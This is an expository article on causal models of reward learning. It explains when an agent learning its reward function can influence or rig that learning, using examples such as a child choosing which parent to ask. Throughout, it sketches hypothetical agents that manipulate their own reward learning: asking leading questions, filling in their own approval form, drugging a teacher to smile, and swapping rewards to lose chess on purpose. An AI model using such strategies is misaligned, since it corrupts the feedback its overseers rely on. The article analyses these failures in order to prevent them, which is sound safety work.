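# Causal models of reward learning: which reward functions an agent can influence

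## What does it mean for an agent to learn its reward function while acting on it?

Reinforcement learning trains software to act well through trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes an action, observes what follows, and acts again. A reward function turns the course of events into a number, the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to maximise its expected reward. A reward function for chess might return 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The reward function is the agent's only specification of its task, so if it is wrong, a more capable agent will just be more effective at doing the wrong thing.

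Designers often get the reward function wrong. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy compares this to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020), a designer usually starts with a simple stand-in for the real goal, sees the agent find some easy behaviour that scores well on it, patches the function, and repeats the process.

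Alternatively, the agent can learn its reward function from people, by watching what they do or asking them what they want. Some agents keep learning it while acting on it, so their actions can change what they learn. Such an agent may be able to choose its own goal. Causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, let us state precisely when this is possible.

### Learning first, or learning on the job

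The best-known method of learning a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) summarises it as trying to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, then maximising that function. When the program finishes the first step before starting the second, the inference can still be wrong, but the program has no incentive to influence the result, because it only starts maximising a reward function after the inference has settled which one.

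Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that learns its reward function and acts on it at the same time, throughout one continuous life. Such an agent is useful because anything that acts in the world will find exploits that nobody foresaw, and a person who is still giving feedback can correct the reward function when that happens. The drawback, they write, is that "the human's feedback is now an optimisation *target*". The agent maximises reward under whichever function it ends up with, and that function depends on what people say, which depends partly on what the agent does. The agent can therefore get reward by steering people towards an answer that makes reward easy to get, just as it can by doing the task well.

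Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question. The supervisor predictably answers "paperclips", and the component that learns the reward function accepts the answer as the supervisor's real preference. In the second, an AI runs a city and learns the residents' preferences from a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself and soon approves all of its own actions, including filling in the form. They add that a more intelligent learner would have recognized the robot's question as leading, since only one answer was plausible whatever the supervisor really wanted. Such an answer carries no information about the supervisor's wishes, and a learner that treats it as information has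 a flaw that the robot can exploit.

The idea of an agent with learned values goes back to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's agent assigns probabilities to many utility functions (a utility function, like a reward function, scores outcomes) and updates them from its record of actions and observations. It scores each possible future by the utility functions it would believe in if that future came about. Armstrong (2015) named the problem this creates in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Armstrong argued that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how hard it will try to manipulate the learning process. The manipulation can be subtle. For example, an agent could question people when they are tired, or phrase its questions ambiguously.

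Armstrong's main example had already appeared in a blog post called *Cake, or death!* An agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmer which is right. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and count that as 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly split and cause three deaths, which it will count at half value, as 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, because 1.5 is more than 1.

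A reader of the blog post objected that the puzzle depends on the meaning of "possible world". The worlds in the example contain only what actually happens, including whether the agent asks. The reader suggested that the puzzle would seem to go away if a world also specified what would happen under every other strategy the agent might follow. Armstrong and colleagues later used this broader notion, which they called an "environment", and much of the theory depends on the distinction between worlds and environments.

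### A child choosing a career

In the running example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, once, and takes the answer as final. Banking yields reward more easily, so the banker reward function, R_B, returns 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, returns 1, whatever the child has done and heard. Each parent has a definite answer, either banker or doctor, so there are four possible environments. The first letter in each environment's label stands for the mother's answer and the last for the father's.

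| Environment | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | banker, reward 10 | banker, reward 10 |
| μ_BD | banker, reward 10 | doctor, reward 1 |
| μ_DB | doctor, reward 1 | banker, reward 10 |
| μ_DD | doctor, reward 1 | doctor, reward 1 |

A child who knows that the environment is μ_BD can pick a career by picking a parent.

The example descends from a stranger one in a 2016 blog post, *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*. There, the agent can ask either Happy Harry, who will say "cake", or Gory Gertrude, who will say "death". There are a hundred Harrys and one Gertrude, but before it asks, the agent is also in charge of raising the next thousand people, in any proportion of Harrys to Gertrudes it likes, so neither answer is obviously what people "really" think. The parents, by contrast, have their answers ready before the child does anything.

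### Notation

The agent takes an action a₁, receives an observation o₁, takes an action a₂, and so on for a fixed number of rounds, n. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history, h. After n rounds it is a complete history. In the career example, n is 1 and there are four complete histories: MB (ask the mother, hear "banker"), MD, FB and FD.

A policy, π, is the agent's rule for acting: for every history, it fixes the probability of each possible next action. An environment, μ, is the corresponding rule for the world, and fixes the probability of each next observation after any history and any action. The probability of a whole history is then a product in which the two rules alternate:

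P(h | π, μ) = P(a₁ | π) × P(o₁ | a₁, μ) × P(a₂ | a₁o₁, π) × P(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂, μ) × …

If the child's policy is to ask the mother with probability 0.7, then in μ_BD the history MB has probability 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and FD has probability 0.3. The other two histories cannot occur.

The agent usually does not know which environment it is in. Its prior, ξ, gives each possible environment an initial probability, and Bayes' rule updates these as the history grows:

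P(μ | h, ξ) = P(h | μ) × P(μ | ξ) / P(h | ξ)

Here P(h | μ) contains only the observation factors of the product above, because the action factors are the same for every environment and cancel. Two agents with the same prior and the same history therefore hold the same beliefs about the environment, even if they followed different policies. If a child starts with all four environments equally likely, asks the mother and hears "banker", the child can rule out μ_DB and μ_DD, which leaves μ_BB and μ_BD equally likely.

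A reward function, R, assigns a number to every complete history, and that number is the reward, r. (Many textbooks hand out reward step by step and call the total the return. Armstrong and colleagues score the whole history at once because the results are easier to see that way.)

What remains is the rule by which the agent learns. A learning process, ρ, gives the probability of each reward function being the right one, given a complete history:

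P(R | h, ρ)

For the child, ρ puts probability 1 on R_B after MB or FB, and probability 1 on R_D after MD or FD, so it makes no difference which parent spoke.

This definition is very permissive. Any process for learning a reward function has to supply at least these probabilities, but so does a rule that ignores all evidence, or one that lets the agent write down whatever it likes. The agent also cannot determine the right ρ from its data alone. In the 2020 post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong imagines someone who keeps going back to a restaurant for the Sichuan hot pot and praises it to friends. Normally that is good evidence that the person likes hot pot, but it is evidence of very little if the restaurant belongs to a mobster to whom the customer owes money. Somebody has to supply the assumptions that distinguish the two cases, and those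 assumptions go into ρ.

With these pieces one can write down what an agent that learns on the job is maximising. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

where h runs over the complete histories and R over the reward functions. For each way things could go, the agent multiplies how likely its policy makes that history by the score the history would get, averaged over the reward functions that ρ would then favour. The policy appears only in the first factor. But when it shifts probability from one history to another, it changes both what happens and which reward function does the judging, and the sum does not distinguish a gain of one kind from a gain of the other.

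In the career example the first kind of gain is missing, since R_B returns 10 and R_D returns 1 on every history. The child can gain only through what it comes to believe its reward function is. Asking the mother is worth 10 times the probability that she says "banker" plus 1 times the probability that she says "doctor", and likewise for the father. The size of the gain also depends on a convention, because the formula adds values from different reward functions as if they shared a scale. If R_D were multiplied by twenty, the child would hope to hear "doctor" instead, even though nothing about how to be a good doctor would have changed.

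### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. A directed path follows arrows from tail to head, and a node's descendants are all the nodes that directed paths from it lead to. Everitt and Hutter explain the idea with a burglar alarm, adapting an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, so both have arrows into "alarm", which has an arrow into "security company calls". The call is a descendant of the burglar, which is not a descendant of anything.

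Such a graph also fixes how the probabilities multiply, with one factor for each node given the nodes that point into it:

P(burglar) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) × P(call | alarm)

The formula for the probability of a history has the same form. Each action depends on the history before it and on the policy, and each observation depends on the history, the latest action and the environment.

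If you hear the alarm, a burglar and an earthquake both become more likely, but if you switch it on yourself, neither does. To calculate the effect of switching it on, we delete the factor for the alarm, since burglars and earthquakes no longer determine whether it rings, and write "on" wherever the alarm appears in the other factors. The security company is just as likely to call in both cases, because it cannot tell who set the alarm off. Pearl writes this deliberate change, called an intervention, as do(alarm = on). Interventions let us predict what happens if we act, and their effects travel only along the arrows, to descendants.

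Selecting a policy is an intervention in the causal graph, so if the graph has no directed path from the policy to the reward function, the agent's choice of policy cannot change the reward function. Learning that meets this condition is called uninfluenceable.

A counterfactual instead answers the question "what would have happened had I done that?" Suppose the alarm rang last night and the company called. Would it have called if the alarm had been disconnected? To answer, we first use what did happen to infer the circumstances we couldn't see, such as whether there was a burglar. Then we suppose the alarm was disconnected, keep those circumstances the same, and work out whether the company would still have called. For an intervention, by contrast, we predict the effect of an action from what the agent knows now.

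In the career example, two agents can agree completely on one of the two questions and still differ on the other. Take two children, Ann and Ben. Ann knows that her parents agree with each other, but not on what, so she gives probability ½ each to μ_BB and μ_DD. Ben doesn't know this and gives ¼ to each of the four environments. Before asking anyone, both children think that each parent, if asked, has an even chance of answering "banker". They agree on every question of the form "what happens if I ask?"

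Then both ask their mother, and both hear "banker". Ann can be certain that the father would have said "banker" too, so she has learned something that was true before she asked and that either parent would have told her. For Ben, the father is still equally likely to have said "banker" or "doctor". He has learned only what his mother thinks, and might just as easily have become a doctor if he had asked his father instead.

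## When can the policy reach the reward function in the causal graph?

Ann and Ben learn by the same rule, but Ann discovers something that was true before she asked, while what Ben learns can depend on whom he asks. Armstrong and colleagues show this difference with two causal graphs that differ only in the arrows into the reward function node.

### Two graphs that differ at one node

Both graphs begin with the agent acting in its environment. The prior ξ has an arrow into the environment μ. The policy π and the history so far have arrows into each action. The environment μ, the history so far and the action just taken have arrows into each observation. The old history, the action and the observation have arrows into the new history, and the last history is the complete history, h_n.

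In one of the graphs, the history graph, h_n and the learning process ρ have arrows into the reward function R. In the other, the environment graph, the arrows into R come from μ and a new node, η (eta), and not from h_n. η is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment.

| Node | Arrows into it in the history graph | Arrows into it in the environment graph |
|---|---|---|
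| Each action | π, the history so far | the same |
| Each observation | μ, the history so far, the latest action | the same |
| Each new history | the old history, the latest action, the latest observation | the same |
| Reward function R | ρ, h_n | η, μ |
| Final reward r | R, h_n | the same |

In the history graph, a directed path runs from the policy π through the actions and h_n to R, so R is a descendant of π. The environment graph has no such path, because R's only parents are μ and η, and π has no path to either. The environment graph resembles graphs that Everitt and Hutter drew in 2019 as causal influence diagrams, which use separate node types for decisions and objectives.

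In both graphs the policy still affects the final reward r, because r is the score that R gives to h_n, which includes the agent's actions. The agent needs this influence, because without it the agent would have no reason to choose one action over another. The environment graph removes only the path through R, along which the agent could get a higher score by changing how it is scored.

The remaining path still allows manipulation. Koen Holtman gives an example in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduces the paper. Suppose a reward function measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and the learning process gives this function probability 1 whatever happens. The agent cannot influence R, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman concludes that the mathematical property is weaker than its name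 suggests, and suggests modelling the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment. The example does show that the property doesn't guarantee a good reward function, and that an agent will still pursue a bad one it cannot change.

### From facts about the environment to beliefs about the reward function

An agent cannot apply η directly, because it sees only its history and never the environment itself. The prior bridges the gap. Given a complete history, the agent can work out how likely each environment is, and η then gives the probability of each reward function in that environment:

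P(R | h_n, η, ξ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ)

The second factor is the agent's belief in μ, updated by Bayes' rule. The first factor does not depend on the history because, in the environment graph, the agent's actions and observations give no further information about R once μ is known. The history therefore affects the agent's beliefs about R only by changing its beliefs about which environment it is in.

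The formula turns any η into a learning process, since it gives a probability for each reward function after each complete history. Armstrong and colleagues define uninfluenceable learning by working backwards from this. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable given the prior ξ if there is some η such that, for every reward function R and every complete history h_n,

P(R | h_n, η, ξ) = P(R | h_n, ρ)

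You can draw any learning process as a history graph, even a harmless one, because the agent has only the history to learn from. The process is harmless if an environment graph could produce the same probabilities. This requires only that a suitable η exists, even if the designer never thought of it and the agent never calculates with it. In that case, each reward function's probability, averaged over all the histories a policy might produce, is the same under every policy, so the process also has the weaker property of being unriggable.

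### One learning process, two priors

Armstrong and colleagues test the definition on two priors, using the same learning process for both. Ann's prior assigns probability ½ to each of μ_BB and μ_DD, and Ben's assigns ¼ to each of the four environments.

For Ann, a suitable η is easy to write down:

P(R_B | η, μ_BB) = 1 and P(R_D | η, μ_BB) = 0

P(R_B | η, μ_DD) = 0 and P(R_D | η, μ_DD) = 1

If either parent says "banker", Ann can rule out μ_DD. The bridge formula then puts all the weight on μ_BB and gives R_B probability 1, as ρ does. If either parent says "doctor", all the weight is on μ_DD and R_D has probability 1, which again matches ρ. That covers all four histories, so the process is uninfluenceable given Ann's prior. (Ann gives the other two environments no probability, so η can take any values there.)

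For Ben, suppose that a suitable η exists. After the history MB (ask the mother, hear "banker"), the environments still possible are μ_BB and μ_BD, and they are equally likely. Since ρ makes R_B certain after MB, the bridge formula requires

½ × P(R_B | η, μ_BB) + ½ × P(R_B | η, μ_BD) = 1

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so both of these must equal 1. In particular, P(R_B | η, μ_BD) = 1.

The history FD (ask the father, hear "doctor") leaves μ_BD and μ_DD, again equally likely, and ρ makes R_D certain. By the same reasoning, P(R_D | η, μ_BD) = 1, so P(R_B | η, μ_BD) = 0. This contradicts the earlier value of 1, so no suitable η exists, and the process is influenceable given Ben's prior.

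η fails in μ_BD, where the parents disagree. It would have to give R_B the same probability in that environment whichever parent Ben asks. But ρ makes banking the right career if he asks one parent and medicine if he asks the other, so the environment alone does not determine which career is right for him.

The proof doesn't depend on Ben's even odds. A weighted average of probabilities can equal 1 only if every probability with nonzero weight equals 1, so the contradiction arises for any child who gives either μ_BD or μ_DB a probability above zero, even one in a million. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a post from 2021, points out that the process is influenceable unless both environments have probability zero. The definition is so strict that it treats a child who slightly doubts that the parents agree the same way as a child who is sure they don't.

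Ben could make his learning uninfluenceable by accepting an answer less quickly. Suppose he decides that if his parents disagree, the two careers are equally likely to be right. Then η gives R_B probability 1 in μ_BB, ½ in μ_BD and μ_DB, and 0 in μ_DD. The probability of R_B rises to ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ if either parent says "banker", and falls to ¼ if either says "doctor". Ben could also decide that only his mother's opinion counts. Her answer would then settle the matter, while his father's would leave him at ½, because he thinks his father's opinion is no evidence of his mother's. Both rules have an η. The original rule has none because it lets either parent settle the question even though Ben thinks they might disagree.

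### The property belongs to a learning process together with a prior

Ann and Ben have the same ρ and expect the same answers, so nobody could tell from ρ or the expected answers whether the learning is uninfluenceable.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the right career. Once the learner (a robot, in the post) has chosen which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and answers for them. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, each history has the same probability as it had for Ben. But there are now only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might have, and that opinion determines the answer whichever parent is asked, so the process is uninfluenceable. These environments are μ_BB and μ_DD, so if Ben believed in the ghost, he would have the same prior as Ann. The post adds that the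 parents could equally well have agreed on an answer in advance.

Since the definition refers to the agent's prior, an agent can also satisfy it by being wrong. Suppose Ann is certain that her parents agree, but the real environment is μ_BD. Her learning process is uninfluenceable given her prior, but her choice of parent still decides her career. She has no motive to exploit this because she doesn't know about it. Holtman worries more generally in the same comment that if people's answers can be influenced, an agent whose prior rules this out is making strange assumptions about the world and may therefore behave unsafely or inefficiently. Holtman had looked for a toy example to make the problem clear but hadn't found a satisfactory one. Ann's mistake illustrates at least part of it. A proof that an agent's learning is uninfluenceable applies to the real world only if the agent's prior is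 reasonably accurate.

### Finding out and deciding

An agent can change its beliefs about R without changing R. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that has already landed. The right reward function is R_H if the coin landed heads and R_T if it landed tails. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain which one is right, while an agent that doesn't look stays at even odds. The agent's policy therefore has a large effect on what it ends up believing.

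In the environment graph, the environment, which includes how the coin landed, has arrows into both R and the agent's observations. An observation can therefore be evidence about R even though no path leads from the observation to R. The agent's choice of whether to look affects how much evidence it gets, but not how the coin landed.

Suppose the agent can also set the coin to heads or tails, and the side it chooses fixes the reward function. Setting the coin gives the agent no evidence about how it originally landed, so both environments remain equally likely. If the agent sets it to heads, R_H is certain, so η must give R_H probability 1 in both environments. If the agent sets it to tails, η must give R_H probability 0 in both. As with Ben, no η can meet both requirements.

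An update rule alone does not show whether an agent is learning a fact or influencing it. The same post gives the example of a coin lying on a rock, which you can visit in an hour. You want to predict which side will be showing an hour after that. Your prior is ½, and after you last see the coin, you can be sure of the answer. This looks like ordinary learning, but the probabilities would be the same if you had turned the coin over during your visit.

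An agent can influence some learning procedures that sound careful. In another of the post's examples, an AI is trying to find out whether people prefer cake or death, and can consult two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. One procedure is to investigate which guard is truthful and, once sure, accept that guard's answer. But suppose the AI is 98% sure which guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It can then stop investigating before it is sure enough to have to accept the answer.

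The post argues for a cruder procedure, in which the AI immediately asks a guard at random and takes the answer as the truth. If the answer is "cake", either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and people prefer death. The AI has ruled out the other two combinations, so it has learned something about the world. This depends on the AI having no control over which guard it asks. The two guards always contradict each other, so an AI that could choose between them would be like a child who can choose which of two disagreeing parents to ask.

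Even then, the AI has learned what a guard said, which may be the opposite of what people want. *Reward function learning the learning process*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives more examples of learning that is uninfluenceable and bad. A robot can ask an adult whether it should cook or wash, or ask an infant, who answers at random. "Do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so are "do the opposite of what the adult wants", "do what the infant says", and a rule that never learns anything. The definition guarantees that the agent is learning a fact about its environment, but the designer still has to choose the right fact.

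### An earlier definition, by the initial state

Armstrong first defined uninfluenceable learning in a 2017 post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, using partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP describes a world that is always in some state, which the agent cannot see directly. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. The agent has no control over the initial state, s₀, so Armstrong located the facts about reward there. A learning process is "initial-state determined" if all of its uncertainty about the reward function comes from uncertainty about s₀. In the notation used here, there must be a rule f, giving the probability of each reward function in each initial state, such that

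P(R | h_n) = Σ_s P(R | f, s) × P(s₀ = s | h_n)

This is the bridge formula with initial states in place of environments and f in place of η.

But chance can also enter a POMDP after the start. In the post's example, an agent can either wait for a human to confirm which of two reward functions is correct or pick one at random. Either way, the result is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The POMDP has a single initial state, and chance decides the result after the agent has acted. The initial state therefore contains no information about the reward function, and even an agent that learns only from the human fails the test.

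Armstrong's solution was to redraw the POMDP so that all randomness is settled in the initial state. One can replace the single initial state with two, one where the human would answer 0 and one where the human would answer 1. An agent that learns only from the human then learns about the initial state, as it should. But one could also draw two initial states that each fix both the human's answer and the agent's random pick, so that the two always match. An agent that accepts its own random pick as its reward function would then pass the test too.

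Armstrong used counterfactuals to exclude the second drawing, and *Counterfactuals on POMDP*, a technical note, works through the calculation. Suppose the agent picked at random and got 1. In the original POMDP, the probability that the human would have answered 0 had the agent waited is ½, because the random pick is independent of the human's answer. In the drawing where the results always match, that probability is 0, because a pick of 1 means the human would also have answered 1. Both versions give every history the same probability, so an agent could never tell them apart by acting and observing, but their counterfactual probabilities differ. Armstrong therefore allowed only redrawings that leave all the counterfactual probabilities unchanged, and called these counterfactually equivalent. Under the 2017 definition, a learning process is uninfluenceable if it is initial-state determined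 in some counterfactually equivalent POMDP.

Ann's and Ben's beliefs differ in the same way. If we replace waiting with asking the mother, and the random pick with asking the father, Ben's beliefs correspond to the original POMDP and Ann's to the version in which the results always match.

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proved that a suitable redrawing always exists for any finite number of rounds. The construction settles every chance event in advance by including a list in the initial state. For each round, and for each state and action, the list records which state would follow and what the agent would observe. Nothing is random after that. For an example with five states, two actions and one round, this general method produces 488,281,250 states, although eight are enough. Armstrong also proved that all the counterfactually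 equivalent POMDPs with no randomness after the initial state allow exactly the same initial-state-determined learning, so the choice of redrawing doesn't matter.

A POMDP that has all of its randomness at the start is equivalent to a set of deterministic environments with a probability for each. *Reward function learning the learning process* defines uninfluenceable learning directly in those terms, so its definition is almost identical to the 2020 one. But the 2020 definition also allows environments that are themselves random, and there it can disagree with the 2017 one. Suppose a child can ask only the mother, and she will toss a coin to decide her answer. Under the 2017 definition, we can move the toss to the start, so the process is uninfluenceable. Under the 2020 definition, the result depends on how the designer describes the environments. If there are two, one for each way the coin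 could land, a suitable η exists. If there is only one, with the toss inside it, η would have to make R_B certain in that environment after one answer and impossible after the other, so the process would count as influenceable even though the child has no choice to make. Describing the possible environments as deterministic removes the discrepancy.

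## Is it enough that the agent cannot push the learning one way on average?

Ben's learning is influenceable, because he thinks his parents might disagree and he lets whichever one he asks settle his career. But he gives each parent an even chance of saying "banker", so his choice of whom to ask doesn't make banking more likely. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot push it one way on average, which is a weaker condition than being uninfluenceable. An agent can check whether its learning is unriggable using only its predictions of what it will observe, whereas being uninfluenceable also depends on which environments the designer thinks produce those observations.

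### The average reward function

Because reward functions return numbers, we can add them together and multiply them by constants. After a complete history h_n, the agent's average reward function is

e(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) × R

If ρ gives R_B probability ¾ and R_D probability ¼, the average is ¾R_B + ¼R_D, which returns 7.75 in the career example.

Armstrong and colleagues define ρ as unriggable given the prior ξ if, from every history h_m, the expected value of this average,

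Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise ρ is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If ρ comes from some η, then for any reward function R,

Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × P(R | h_n, ρ)

= Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ)

= Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_m, ξ)

The second line replaces ρ with the bridge formula. The third uses the fact that, in Bayesian reasoning, your future belief averaged over everything you might observe equals your present belief. The policy π does not appear in the last line, so no policy can change the expected probability of R.

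The general fact is called "conservation of expected evidence". *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an example: deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should. In 2015, Armstrong proposed the same rule for values and called it "conservation of expected ethics". An agent may learn which values are correct, but no action should change what it expects to conclude.

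When ρ is unriggable, the average reward function also makes sense partway through an episode. We define e(h_m) as the expected final average from h_m onwards, and it doesn't matter which policy we use to calculate it. Then for any next action a,

e(h_m) = Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) × e(h_m a o)

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler can choose how much to bet, and so how far the total might move, but cannot change its expected value. Similarly, Ben can leave his average at ½R_B + ½R_D by not asking (if he has that option), or make it jump to R_B or R_D by asking. Either way, its expected value is ½R_B + ½R_D.

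Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its job is to cook or to clean, and has already cooked two pizzas. If its learning is riggable, it may try to get "cook" confirmed just so that the pizzas count. Unriggable learning removes this odd motive, because nothing the robot does can raise the credit it expects for the pizzas.

### Checking the parents

If Ben asks his mother, she says "banker" in μ_BB and μ_BD, which have a total probability of ½, so the average reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D. If he asks his father, his father says "banker" in μ_BB and μ_DB, which also have a total probability of ½, so the average is the same. Choosing a parent at random doesn't change it either. The process is therefore unriggable given Ben's prior, even though it is influenceable.

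More generally, the mother says "banker" with probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_BD), and the father with probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_DB). These are equal exactly when P(μ_BD) = P(μ_DB). Unriggable learning requires only this equality, while uninfluenceable learning requires P(μ_BD) and P(μ_DB) to both be zero.

For the child who knows that the environment is μ_BD, the expected average is R_B after asking the mother and R_D after asking the father, so the process is riggable. The process isn't really learning either, since the child already knew both answers.

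Unriggable learning can still go wrong in a mild way. Suppose the robot can ask either an adult or an infant what its job is, and accepts the first answer it gets. If it thinks each has a 50% chance of saying "cook", independently of the other, the process is unriggable. The robot has no reason to prefer the adult, so it will ask the infant if the infant is closer.

### Swapping the reward and losing on purpose

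Armstrong and colleagues describe a worse case. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white with the reward function R_W, which returns 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black with the reward function 1 − R_W. Either way, the agent should try to beat its opponent. But before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

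| Choice before the toss | Heads: the agent plays white | Tails: the agent plays black |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | R_W | 1 − R_W |
| Swap | 1 − R_W | R_W |

R_W and 1 − R_W each have probability ½ in both rows, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games against this opponent when it tries to win, it can raise its expected reward from about ½ to almost 1 by swapping and then losing on purpose.

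The definition misses this because it averages the reward function over both results of the toss. The swap doesn't change that average, only which reward function goes with which side. This pairing matters because how easily the agent can satisfy a reward function depends on which side the agent is playing.

Armstrong had found a version of this problem in 2015, in a variant of the cake-or-death puzzle. The agent is still evenly split, but either cakes or deaths may now be the easy option, meaning it can produce three of them instead of one. It will find out which is easy before it acts. If it learns nothing more about values, it will produce three of the easy one and count each at half value, for a total of 1.5. If a reliable source offers to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one", it will avoid hearing this, because it would then produce one of the hard one at full value, for a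 total of 1. If it expected to hear that the moral value was the easy one, it would expect a total of 3 and be eager to ask. The puzzle treats cake and death symmetrically, so the expected probability of each stays at ½ whatever the agent does, and conservation of expected ethics holds.

Armstrong's remedy was to require the rule to hold conditional on every fact h:

E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

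for every action a and every utility function u. This blocks the trick. Given that death is easy, an agent that would learn from asking that the hard option is moral must already treat cake as moral, so it gains nothing by not asking. It would also rule out the chess swap, since given that the coin will land heads, swapping turns R_W into 1 − R_W. If h describes the whole environment, the condition says that no action can change a reward function's probability once the environment is given, which is very close to requiring an η. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent in general, and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful unless one restricted the facts it covered.

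A year later, *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) returned to the weaker rule and listed five things an AI might do if it learns its values from people's answers. It could avoid asking, ask casually, or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or a robot that predicts how people will answer and rewires them to give the opposite answer. All five options satisfy the rule when the two answers are equally likely, but the reversal breaks it otherwise. For example, if the AI expected the answer "cake" with probability 0.7, reversing the answers would lower that probability to 0.3.

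### Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable twin

Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any learning process ρ that is unriggable given a prior ξ, there is an uninfluenceable learning process ρ′ with its own set of environments and its own prior ξ′. The new prior predicts the same observations as the old one after every history and action, and ρ′ has the same average reward function as ρ after every complete history. The new set of environments can always be the set of all deterministic environments.

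The proof builds the twin starting from e(h₀), the average reward function before anything has happened. In a deterministic environment, each sequence of actions leads to definite observations, and each observation changes the average by a definite amount. The twin's rule, η′, adds all these changes to e(h₀), including those from actions the agent never takes, and assigns the total to that environment as its reward function. The prior ξ′ treats what would happen after different sequences of actions as independent wherever it can. When the agent acts, it therefore finds out the changes along its own path, while the changes along the other paths still average to zero because e is a martingale. This leaves the average reward function that ρ would have given.

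For Ben, the starting average is ½R_B + ½R_D. An answer of "banker" adds ½R_B − ½R_D, and an answer of "doctor" subtracts the same amount. Adding the changes for both parents gives one reward function per environment:

| Environment | Reward function in the twin | Reward it returns |
|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | (3/2)R_B − ½R_D | 14.5 |
| μ_BD | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| μ_DB | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| μ_DD | (3/2)R_D − ½R_B | −3.5 |

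After MB, the environments μ_BB and μ_BD are equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is

½ × ((3/2)R_B − ½R_D) + ½ × (½R_B + ½R_D) = R_B

After FD, μ_BD and μ_DD are equally likely, and the same calculation gives R_D. The other two histories work the same way.

No η can reproduce Ben's own learning process, so the twin matches only the averages of that process. After MB, Ben is certain of R_B, while the twin is evenly split between two other reward functions that average to R_B but that nobody proposed. The twin isn't unique. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one could instead use 2R_B in μ_BB, 2R_D in μ_DD, and zero in both environments where the parents disagree.

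A twin is possible because deterministic environments usually far outnumber histories, which leaves plenty of freedom in choosing η′. For example, two actions, two observations and two rounds give 16 complete histories but 64 deterministic environments.

Sometimes the extra environments must include impossible ones. In another example from the same paper, the parents write down their answers and the child then chooses a parent. Only the chosen parent's answer counts, but both are revealed, so the child ends up knowing the environment exactly. In μ_BD, η′ would have to give R_B if the child chose the mother and R_D if the child chose the father, so the original four environments are not enough. The theorem's construction adds twelve in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. In one of them, the papers show "banker, doctor" if the child picks the mother and "banker,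 banker" if the child picks the father.

The sixteen environments are equally likely under ξ′. If the child picks the father and sees "banker, banker", four environments remain, one for each pair of answers the child might have seen from the mother. The mother's answer is "banker" in two of them and "doctor" in the other two, so the changes due to her answers cancel and the average is R_B, as it should be. The agent's predictions are as accurate as before because the effects of the impossible environments cancel out, but the "facts about the environment" it is learning now include facts about a world in which ink rearranges itself.

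### A ghost and a diary

The ghost that possesses whichever parent Ben asks gives a more natural uninfluenceable version, and it keeps the original reward functions. The ghost can be more likely to favour one career than the other. Whenever P(μ_BD) = P(μ_DB), we can give it probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_BD) of favouring banking. Each parent then says "banker" as often as before, so all four histories keep their probabilities.

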